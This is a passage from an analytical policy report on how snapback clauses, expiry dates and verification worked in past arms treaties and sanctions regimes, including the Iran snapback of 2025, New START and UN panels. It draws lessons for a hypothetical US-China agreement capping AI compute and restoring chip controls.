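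President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop observing some of them, and by July it had exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. In January 2020 it abandoned the remaining limits on enrichment. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and a bomb needs roughly 90 percent.

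The snapback clause did not deter these breaches, but the case is a poor test of deterrence. By 2019, American sanctions that the clause did not cover had removed much of the deal's economic benefit to Iran, so Iran had less to lose than negotiators had assumed in 2015.

In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the snapback clause. The UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire, and the Council had just rejected an American draft resolution to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic had joined the United States in voting for the draft. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. He argued that the United States could still invoke the clause because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant in the deal.

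Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. They argued that the United States had announced in 2018 that it was ending its participation, and so could not keep a right that belonged only to participants. Many of them also wanted to save what was left of the deal. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency, declined to act without agreement among the members, and nobody put a draft to a vote. The United States declared the sanctions back in force after thirty days. The UN Secretariat did nothing to restore them, other governments carried on as before, and the Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

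After a valid notice, the sanctions would have returned unless the Council acted to prevent it. They did not return because almost nobody accepted this notice as valid. Even an automatic clause therefore depends on other governments agreeing that someone has triggered it. The objection that mattered came from American allies, whose cooperation would have given the sanctions much of their force.

### The votes of September 2025

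The E3 had enough grounds for a complaint years before they gave notice, and no veto could have blocked them. They formally raised Iran's breaches with the other participants in January 2020 but did not go to the Security Council because they hoped to revive the deal. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, an AFP report in Arab News. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran barred inspectors from them.

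The approaching expiry of the snapback power seems to explain the timing better than any new breach. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran accounted for its enriched uranium, met its obligations to inspectors and resumed direct talks with Washington. In March 2026, the American representative told the Council that Iran had rejected all of this, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, 2026).

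The E3 gave notice on 28 August. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, explains in *Iran* (2025) that South Korea, as Council president, then tabled the draft to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

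Russia and China tried once more to delay the return of sanctions by proposing to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months, until 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions*, 2025). That draft also received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions on 26 September (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The thirty days ended at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 27 September, and the E3, the United States and the UN Secretariat have treated the six old resolutions as binding since 28 September.

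Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so no Western country had to use its veto. The clause still decided the outcome, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution even if all nine opponents of continued relief had voted for it. The old sanctions would then have ended permanently on 18 October.

| Case | Who could start the return | What could stop it | Who objected | Result |
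|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1993 | Secretary-General's report, then a Council vote | Report of full compliance within five days | No Council member | Embargo returned |
| Bosnia, 1995–96 | High Representative or force commander | Council vote within five days | Nobody had occasion to | Never triggered |
| Iran, 2020 | United States, by its own account | Council vote within 30 days | 13 of the other 14 members | Other governments ignored it |
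| Iran, 2025 | E3 | Council vote within 30 days | Russia and China, among others | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China reject them |

### Did the clause operate in law?

Russia first argues that the E3 lost the right to use the clause because they broke the deal themselves. In its view, they failed to deliver the promised economic benefits to Iran and illegally kept their own sanctions in place after 18 October 2023, when the deal required the European Union to lift them. Russia appeals to the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that breaches an agreement cannot invoke it for its own benefit.

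Russia's second argument is that the E3 had to take their complaint through the deal's dispute process before going to the Council. Russia maintains that their complaint of January 2020 never properly started that process, so the notice of August 2025 was void and the September vote had no effect. On this reading, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the whole Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. China agrees. Its deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, added that American withdrawal, economic pressure and military action had caused the crisis, according to the Iranian site Tabnak, in *دست رد چین بر تحریمهای آمریکا علیه ایران*.

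Britain and France answer that they followed paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution. They say Iran's breaches were significant, and Britain points to more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over six years. The Council then voted and rejected continued sanctions relief. According to Security Council Report (2025), both countries also hold that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed, while others, including the one providing for the Secretary-General's regular reports, remain in force.

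The E3 have the better argument on expiry. Under paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231, the termination planned for 18 October would not happen if the old sanctions had already returned, so Russia can rely on the date only if the notice was invalid. The resolution's wording also offers little support for the clean hands argument. Paragraph 11 lets any participant give notice of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance, without requiring that the participant itself has complied. Russia has to base that requirement on general principles of law.

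Russia's procedural argument is stronger. The JCPOA describes notice to the Council as the step after a failed attempt to settle the dispute, and the E3 gave notice more than five years after they complained. They can reply that five years of talks had clearly not settled anything, and that paragraph 11 does not require the earlier steps. No court has ruled on the question.

The parties to an AI agreement could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in the text whether a government that has broken its own promises may still give notice, and how long a complaint remains valid if talks drag on. A violator's allies would probably still find something to dispute, but they would have fewer grounds for objecting.

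Neither side has changed its position since. The Secretariat still issues reports under the resolution, starting with *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) two months after the disputed expiry. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran objected to the latest one in a letter of 2 December 2026, repeating its position that the resolution and everything created under it ended in October 2025.

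### Where the vetoes came back

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but running them requires further decisions that the reverse vote did not cover. These include choosing a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions (the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it), appointing a panel of experts to investigate violations, and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies. Russia and China have used these decisions to obstruct the sanctions.

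The first clash came in December 2025, over the regular meeting on Resolution 2231. Slovenia, as Council president, left the meeting off the month's programme because members disagreed about whether the issue was still on the agenda. Several members asked for it anyway. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the agenda item "non-existent" and objected to hearing from the European Union, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

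In March 2026 the United States held the Council presidency and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. In response, Russia and China blocked the Council's programme for the month and the committee's draft report. The United States still convened the meeting on 12 March, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Eleven members voted to proceed, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The Council split the same way in July, according to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

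The American representative argued that Russia and China, by formally objecting to the report, had shown that the committee existed. But they could hardly have blocked the report without objecting, and the committee achieved little afterward. In April, Russia and China apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the experts the Secretariat had proposed for the panel. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who should chair its other subsidiary bodies in 2026.

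On 17 September 2026, Russia and China ended the panel's mandate by vetoing a resolution to renew it, which eleven Security Council members supported. The panel had existed only on paper because members had never agreed on whom to appoint, Nichols (2026) reported for Reuters in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

| Decision | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
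| Keep the sanctions lifted | Nine votes and no veto | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| Hold a Council meeting on them | Nine votes, with no right of veto | Meetings took place |
| Appoint a committee chair and experts | Consensus | Blocked |
| Renew the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed |

In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, a Foreign Office statement to the General Assembly, Britain conceded that the panel would no longer operate but insisted that the sanctions still bound every state. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee still had no chair in September, and that the United States now wants a group of willing countries to monitor the sanctions outside the UN. Such a group could publish evidence, as a similar group has done for North Korea since Russia ended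 the UN panel there in 2024, but Russia and China would have no reason to accept its findings.

For an AI agreement, the most useful lesson of this case is probably that restored penalties need a monitoring body that objectors cannot block. Suppose the parties to the example agreement restored chip controls by reverse vote but chose the head of the technical body by consensus and renewed its budget every year. China's supporters could let the controls return, then block the appointment or the budget so that nobody could report which companies were evading the controls. To prevent this, the chair could rotate in a fixed order, inspectors could stay in place until the parties agreed on replacements, and the body's mandate and funding could last as long as the penalties. The parties could agree on these terms most easily at the start, before anyone knew who the violator would be.

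### Which states applied the sanctions?

Many governments treated the UN sanctions on Iran as back in force. The European Union restored its own measures on 29 September 2025, and Turkey froze the assets of Iranian individuals and companies two days later. According to France, governments from several regions had notified the UN sanctions committee of exemptions or requested them by March 2026. They would have had no need to do so if they believed the sanctions no longer existed. The United States reported that the committee had approved some of the requests.

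Russia and China take the opposite view, and the most serious alleged violations involve Russia. The US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. According to a VOA editorial, which gives the American government's position, Russia also supplied attack helicopters in January 2026 and repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran. The restored resolutions prohibit deliveries of such aircraft and vehicles to Iran, as well as all Iranian arms exports.

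These claims come from one side of the dispute, and the panel that would have investigated them never started work. The claims are consistent with Russia's declared position, since a government that considers an embargo void has no legal reason to observe it. But the trade began before the sanctions returned. Western governments had been accusing Russia of buying Iranian drones since 2022, when the limits in Resolution 2231 still applied. The restored embargo does not appear to have stopped the arms trade between the two countries, and outsiders cannot say with confidence whether it reduced the trade.

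In the earlier model of deterrence, a violator that stood to gain 10 complied when the penalty was likely to return, because it expected to lose 14.4. If some states refuse to apply the penalty and only a share s of it remains, the expected loss falls to 14.4 × s, which exceeds 10 only if s is above about 0.69. The violator therefore cheats if the states that refuse account for more than about 31 percent of the penalty, even though the clause itself works perfectly.

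The damage an objection does therefore depends on how much of the restricted supply the objector controls. Russia was one of Iran's main arms suppliers, so its refusal removed much of the value of an arms embargo. Russia exports no advanced AI chips, so its refusal to restore chip controls on China would barely weaken them. A refusal by a country that makes the chips, or the machines that produce them, would do far more damage.

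### Did Iran change course?

The threat of sanctions may have led Iran to make a small concession. On 9 September 2025, twelve days after the E3 gave notice, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. The E3 did not think this was enough to stop the process. When the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister declared that the Cairo agreement no longer applied. Because the penalty works mainly as a threat, Iran had much more reason to make concessions before the deadline than after it.

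Inspections have weakened since then. In July 2026 the UN's political affairs chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost track of activities at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities and did not believe it could recover that knowledge. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. By November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter, and the stockpile of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

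The clause is not to blame for this. Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites in June 2025, two months before the E3 gave notice. It says it still refuses access because of the attacks and threats of more. According to *ایران* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster IRIB News, Iran's mission in Vienna argued in November 2026 that the country's inspection agreement has no provisions for wartime, and that the United States could use what inspectors learned to choose new targets. Iran has an interest in presenting itself as the victim, but a government whose nuclear sites have just been bombed might well resist revealing where its uranium is, with or without UN sanctions.

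The war of 2026 makes the effect of the sanctions even harder to isolate. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck countries across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April. Russia has argued that the Western powers rejected its proposed six-month extension because they never wanted a diplomatic settlement and were preparing for another war. The return of sanctions may have made talks harder. But an earlier round of attacks on Iran came before the snapback notice, and the February attacks began when the proposed extension would still have been in force, so a delay alone would not have guaranteed peace.

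The economic damage also has several causes. American sanctions have applied since 2018, and Washington added more than two dozen people and companies on 23 November 2026, according to Shorouk News' *عقوبات أمريكية جديدة على شبكات صرافة وشركات مرتبطة بإيران*. Iran was still demanding an end to an American naval blockade that month, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*. Nobody has separated the economic damage caused by the restored UN sanctions from that caused by these measures and the war.

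The one apparent concession has the same problem. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran and the United States agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium and to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. That would be a large change in policy if Iran carried it out, but it followed nearly four months of conflict. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement. In July, France accused Iran of breaking the memorandum by attacking ships and neighbouring states. Five months after the signing, inspectors still had no access to the uranium.

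The restored sanctions could still affect a settlement. France has made a sound nuclear agreement its condition for lifting them, and it could veto their removal until it got one, even if the United States wanted a quicker deal. Iran would then have to negotiate the removal of sanctions that it insists ended in 2015.

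## Do expiry dates help agreements survive?

Resolution 2231 had an expiry date, which is why Russia and China can claim that it has ended. Many other arms agreements and sanctions have had expiry dates, so there is a record of what happens when those dates arrive. That record needs careful reading, because governments may ignore a treaty that is still in force and sometimes respect limits that no longer bind them.

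### Five treaties and their dates

| Agreement | Term | Renewal rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To 31 December 1936 at the earliest | Continued until two years after any member gave notice | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years from 5 March 1970 | A majority of members had to choose between an indefinite extension and further fixed terms | Members extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995 |
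| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years from 3 October 1972 | None, but both sides promised to negotiate a replacement | Lapsed in October 1977, though both sides kept to its limits |
| START I (1991) | 15 years from 5 December 1994 | Five-year extensions if both sides agreed | Lapsed in December 2009, and its successor took effect 14 months later |
| New START (2010) | Ten years from 5 February 2011 | An extension of up to five years if both sides agreed | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, lapsed in February 2026 |

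The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Article XXIII, in the copy on the online library ibiblio, kept the treaty in force until the end of 1936 and then until two years after any member gave notice, so it had no fixed expiry date. One member's notice would end the treaty for all five.

Japan resented the Washington Naval Treaty's ratio, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Time magazine wrote that all the world had long expected it.

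The date also let Japan's navy plan ahead. Its designers began work on the Yamato class of battleships in 1934, and a shipyard laid down the first, the Yamato, in November 1937, ten months after the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons had lapsed. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons. Designing it broke no rule, so this is an early example of the lawful preparation that Finke expects from AI developers who think a cap will end.

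Finke cites the treaty's relative success as one reason to sometimes leave out a withdrawal clause. The treaty suggests that a first term that members cannot leave can hold, since for more than thirteen years no member could lawfully withdraw in peacetime. But after that, any member could end the whole agreement without giving a reason, and one did so at the first opportunity.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 committed the members to a conference in 1935 to write a successor treaty, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan walked out of that conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a weaker treaty that was to run to the end of 1942, but war broke out before it expired. The 1930 treaty's rules on how submarines should treat merchant ships had no time limit and outlived the limits on tonnage, but both Germany and the United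 States disregarded them in the Second World War.

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, had a much shorter term. According to a State Department account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks and was still adding some 200 a year, while the United States had added none since 1967 and was instead fitting several warheads to each missile. A freeze therefore stopped a Soviet build-up but also fixed a Soviet lead in launchers, which Washington could probably accept more easily for five years than permanently.

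The American delegation tried to make the deadline matter by tying it to the ABM Treaty, which had no end date. In a statement reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, the delegation warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides had not agreed fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no new agreement in that time. In September 1977 both governments announced that they would keep to the expired limits while they continued negotiating, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for almost 25 more years.

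According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, Article XVII required the parties to meet at least a year before the treaty's 15-year term ended and allowed any number of five-year extensions. By 2009 the United States and Russia wanted a replacement, but they had not finished it when START I lapsed. A 2002 treaty still limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012, but it had no inspections of its own.

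When inspections resumed under New START, they were less intrusive. Under the old treaty, American monitors had permanently watched the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk. New START only required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the parties may have dropped continuous monitoring because of its cost and because they trusted each other more. Russia also had a reason to let it lapse, because by then only Russia was hosting monitors.

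### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only one of the five whose members turned a fixed term into an indefinite one. Article X called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Letting it lapse was not an option, and no single government could block the decision.

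Several non-nuclear states still wanted a series of fixed terms. They had given up nuclear weapons in return for the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament, and each renewal would have been a chance to demand progress. They settled for a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The conference then adopted the indefinite extension without a vote.

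The date gave these governments bargaining power, but they could use it only once. States finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Non-nuclear states can complain about this at every review conference, but they can no longer withhold an extension.

The treaty has lasted well. Finke finds that only one member, North Korea, has used the withdrawal clause. Making the treaty permanent may have contributed less to this than it seems, because a majority willing to do that would presumably have renewed it for another 25 years instead.

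### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Both countries had made the required reductions by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the approaching expiry date to get Russia to freeze all its warheads, including the short-range ones the treaty did not cover, in return for a short extension. Russia accepted a one-year freeze in principle, but the two sides did not settle how to verify it. President Joe Biden then offered the full five-year extension without conditions, and the governments agreed on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed.

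Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Washington would use the five-year extension to pursue limits on all of Russia's nuclear weapons and to reduce the dangers from China's arsenal, Defense Daily reported. Preliminary talks with Russia had barely begun when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the extension did not lead to a successor agreement.

It did not bring back the inspections either, which the two sides had halted in 2020 because of the pandemic. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on weapons. If they did so until the final day, when neither could have had much hope of renewal, that would count against the prediction that parties start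 to cheat once they expect an agreement to end. But without inspections or exchanged data, neither could fully check whether the other was complying.

The treaty allowed an extension of "no more than five years", and the parties had used all five. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the United States did not respond. After the treaty lapsed, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that extending it would not have been in his country's interest even if the law had allowed it (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). He objected that the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's short-range weapons.

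Since 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals or given either side a right to inspect the other's. The Kremlin said that negotiators from the two countries, who met in Abu Dhabi that week, saw a need to start talks quickly. Axios reported that they had also discussed observing the expired limits informally for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments did agree to restore a high-level military channel closed since 2021.

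Six months after the expiry, there was no dialogue on arms control and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

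Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits of its own.

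Outsiders would struggle to tell whether either side has since exceeded the old limits. Fox News reported that experts estimate each side has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. That figure is not comparable with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although some can carry as many as 20. Under the treaty, inspectors could have counted the warheads on individual missiles.

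### Sanctions without an end date

The target of sanctions usually wants them to end, and permanent members of the Security Council may disagree about whether they should. The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and gave it no end date. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. That agreement required nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or Britain could keep the ban in place on its own.

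A permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from ending a measure, which lawyers call a "reverse veto". This is different from the reverse vote in a snapback clause.

In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and President Bill Clinton said they would last as long as Saddam Hussein did. Iraq therefore had little reason to think that full compliance would bring relief, so the sanctions gave it much less incentive to comply.

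By then, France, Russia and China all favoured easing the embargo but could not do so without American and British consent. In December 1999 the Council offered, as a compromise, to suspend the civilian sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days if Iraq cooperated with a new team of inspectors, but Iraq refused. The Council lifted the civilian sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown Iraq's government.

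The Council began to put time limits on new sanctions in 2000. That May it imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries signed a peace agreement in December, and the embargo lapsed the following May. In July 2000 the Council banned imports of uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone for 18 months, and in December it imposed new measures on the Taliban for one year.

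A time limit keeps the veto but changes who can use it. If the Iraqi embargo had expired each year, the United States would have needed Russia's consent to keep it, because Russia could have vetoed a renewal.

### Mali and North Korea

Russia used this power over sanctions in Mali. The Council had imposed travel bans and asset freezes from 2017 on people who obstructed a peace agreement there, and by 2023 these sanctions covered eight people. Mali's military government, which employed Russia's Wagner mercenaries, asked the Council to end the sanctions. A panel of experts monitoring them had just accused Malian forces and their foreign partners of serious abuses.

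On 30 August 2023, thirteen members voted to renew both the sanctions and the panel for a year, but Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. Russia proposed one final year of sanctions with no panel to monitor them, but no other member voted for its draft. The sanctions lapsed the next day.

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia cannot end them if the United States, Britain or France objects. But the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, again with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date. It also had a more immediate interest in closing the panel, which had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons.

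All UN members are still legally required to apply the sanctions on North Korea, but no UN panel now investigates violations. Eleven governments formed their own monitoring team in October 2024, but it has no UN mandate. The team published its first report, on the arms trade between Russia and North Korea, in May 2025.

Members probably ended up with permanent penalties and temporary monitors because each seemed reasonable when they agreed to it. Some members wanted sanctions that a country protecting the target could not end, and others wanted regular control over the investigators' work and budget. As a result, one country could end the monitoring without persuading the others to lift the sanctions.

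### The European Union's six-month renewals

The European Union uses even shorter terms. It introduced its main economic sanctions against Russia in July 2014, for a year, and has since renewed them for six months at a time. It must also renew a separate list of people and companies under travel bans and asset freezes every six months. Each renewal requires all 27 governments to agree, so any one of them can end the sanctions by refusing.

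None has done so. The December 2025 renewal, which extended the economic sanctions to 31 July 2026, was the 22nd in a row. If each renewal had independently had a 97 percent chance of success, the chance of 22 in a row would have been only about 50 percent. Governments evidently found ways to get reluctant members to agree.

EU governments sometimes had to make concessions to renew the sanctions on Russia. In January 2025, Hungary held up renewal of the economic sanctions after Ukraine stopped the transit of Russian gas, and it relented when the European Commission offered assurances on energy security. That March, it threatened to block renewal of the list of people under sanctions. The other governments agreed to remove four people from the list, including the fertiliser billionaire Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor and Russia's sports minister. These concessions were small compared with the sanctions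 as a whole, but Hungary could ask for more every six months.

The renewal votes mattered more once governments considered using Russia's frozen central bank reserves to support Ukraine, because a single veto could have released about €210 billion. In December 2025 the EU therefore used emergency economic powers to ban the return of this money, and the ban did not need renewing every six months. It passed over Hungary's objections by qualified majority, a weighted vote that one or two governments cannot block. The change suggests that most members saw the expiry date as a liability once it let one government release so much money.

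| Sanctions | Term of the penalties | What one member could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| UN on Iraq, 1990–2003 | No end date | A permanent member could keep them |
| UN on Mali, 2017–2023 | One year at a time | A permanent member could end them |
| UN on North Korea, since 2006 | No end date, but annual renewal of the panel until 2024 | A permanent member could keep the penalties or end the monitoring |
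| EU economic sanctions on Russia, since 2014 | Six months at a time after the first year | Any member state could end them |

### Who gains when the date arrives

These cases suggest that an expiry date gives bargaining power to whichever government would prefer the agreement to lapse. Suppose that continuing an agreement benefits one government by 10 a year and harms another by 2. If the agreement has no end date and neither can leave alone, the second government must persuade the first to give up something it values at 10, and has little to offer in return. If the agreement expires every year, the second can refuse to renew it without a concession worth at least 2, and the first would be willing to give up as much as 10.

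Japan wanted to be free of naval limits, which the Washington treaty allowed after 1936. Russia wanted to end the monitoring in Mali, and the expiry date let it do so against the wishes of thirteen other members. In 2026 the Trump administration preferred no treaty to one that left out China, so it did not accept Russia's offer to extend the treaty's limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members avoided this problem because the renewal clause did not allow a dissatisfied minority to let the treaty expire.

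A government can benefit from an expiry date even if it does not want the agreement to expire. If Hungary gains a little from renewal and the others gain much more, Hungary can still threaten a veto and hope that the others will not risk finding out whether it is bluffing. Repeated renewals make this tactic more useful, though a government that threatens too often may push the others to change the rules.

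SALT II does not fit this account well. The two sides signed it in 1979 to replace the Interim Agreement, but the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan opposed the treaty in his presidential campaign and had no legal duty to observe it. Yet he kept to its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 had it entered into force, but Reagan did not repudiate its limits until 1986.

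Reagan may well have disliked the treaty but disliked its absence more, since the Soviet Union could have quickly added warheads to its large missiles. But inferring a government's preferences from its later actions can make every case fit this kind of explanation. Japan, Russia in the Mali dispute and the second Trump administration had all made their objections known before the date arrived. Reagan had too, yet he kept the limits for years. Fear of what the Soviet Union would do seems to have restrained him more than any date or legal duty.

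The SALT I Interim Agreement lapsed in October 1977 and START I did not take effect until December 1994, so for 17 years no treaty in force capped U.S. and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear forces. Political promises covered the first nine of those years. These dates contradict the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), which reported that New START's expiry left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Treaties with end dates can form a long series, as Koremenos argues, but this series had a 17-year gap.

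Agreements without end dates can also end. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty after almost 30 years and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after 31. START I and New START, which had end dates, each lasted 15 years. Four treaties are too few to show that open-ended agreements last longer, and the states that signed them chose whether to include an end date. They may have accepted an indefinite term where they expected their interests to change less, in which case the lack of an end date would explain little of the difference.

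The wider record is also small, consisting of five treaties, four of which involved Washington and Moscow, and a handful of sanctions. These cases are not independent, because the invasion of Ukraine affected New START, the North Korean panel and the EU sanctions. They are good evidence of how an expiry date can change bargaining power, since governments openly used the date as leverage in several of them. But there are too few cases to show whether agreements with expiry dates survive longer on average.

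In the example agreement, the expiry date would end both the compute cap and the suspension of chip controls. If the United States still had the lead after three years, it could probably accept this more easily than China, which would lose its access to advanced chips. The United States could then demand concessions for renewal, much as a dissatisfied party would in Koremenos's theory. If China had caught up and could make enough chips of its own, it might have the advantage instead. Neither government can know at the outset which of them the expiry date will favour, so both have a reason to spend the term improving their position.

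The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers one way to reduce this danger. The parties could agree that a conference in the third year will decide how long the cap continues, with another fixed term as the shortest option. The United States and China are unlikely to let a majority of smaller states decide this for them. They could instead make another three-year term the default and require both to agree to a longer or shorter one. A government that wanted to leave would then have to use a withdrawal clause, give notice and explain its reasons.

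## Can a breach be detected in time?

Every design depends on what the parties can learn about one another, but each needs different information. Snapback needs proof of a breach quickly enough for the penalty to matter. A sunset clause can work with slower evidence, because at renewal the parties review how each of them behaved over several years. But it needs a record that both sides trust and early warning of what a party is preparing to do once the agreement expires. An open-ended agreement needs monitoring for as long as it lasts, and relaxing it requires evidence that the parties have met the conditions for doing so.

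Evidence about relaxation conditions may be the hardest to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from MIRI researchers, explains that secure hardware could help confirm that the model an inspector tests is the one a company uses. But researchers do not yet know how to test many of the properties that matter, so the parties could agree on a test result and still disagree about what it proves.

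A compute cap is easier to check, though still hard. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

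The table lists the main methods. Most of the times are rough estimates from these two reports of how long determined governments would need.

| Method | What it shows | Time to put in place | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Under a year | Chips that nobody declared |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there | Under two years | Undeclared sites and most of what chips compute |
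| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Available now | Small or disguised sites |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Unknown, with only early tests so far | Some disguised training |
| Traffic records and repeated computations | Whether declared work took place | Months to several years | Undeclared sites |
| New functions built into chips | Where each chip is and what it runs | Several years | Older chips |
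| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and their purpose | Quick to start | Whatever insiders keep to themselves |

### Finding the chips

The technical body in the example agreement would have to find the chips before it could check what they compute. Each owner would have to list its AI chips and their locations in a registry and report every sale. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips. New chips are easier to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre.

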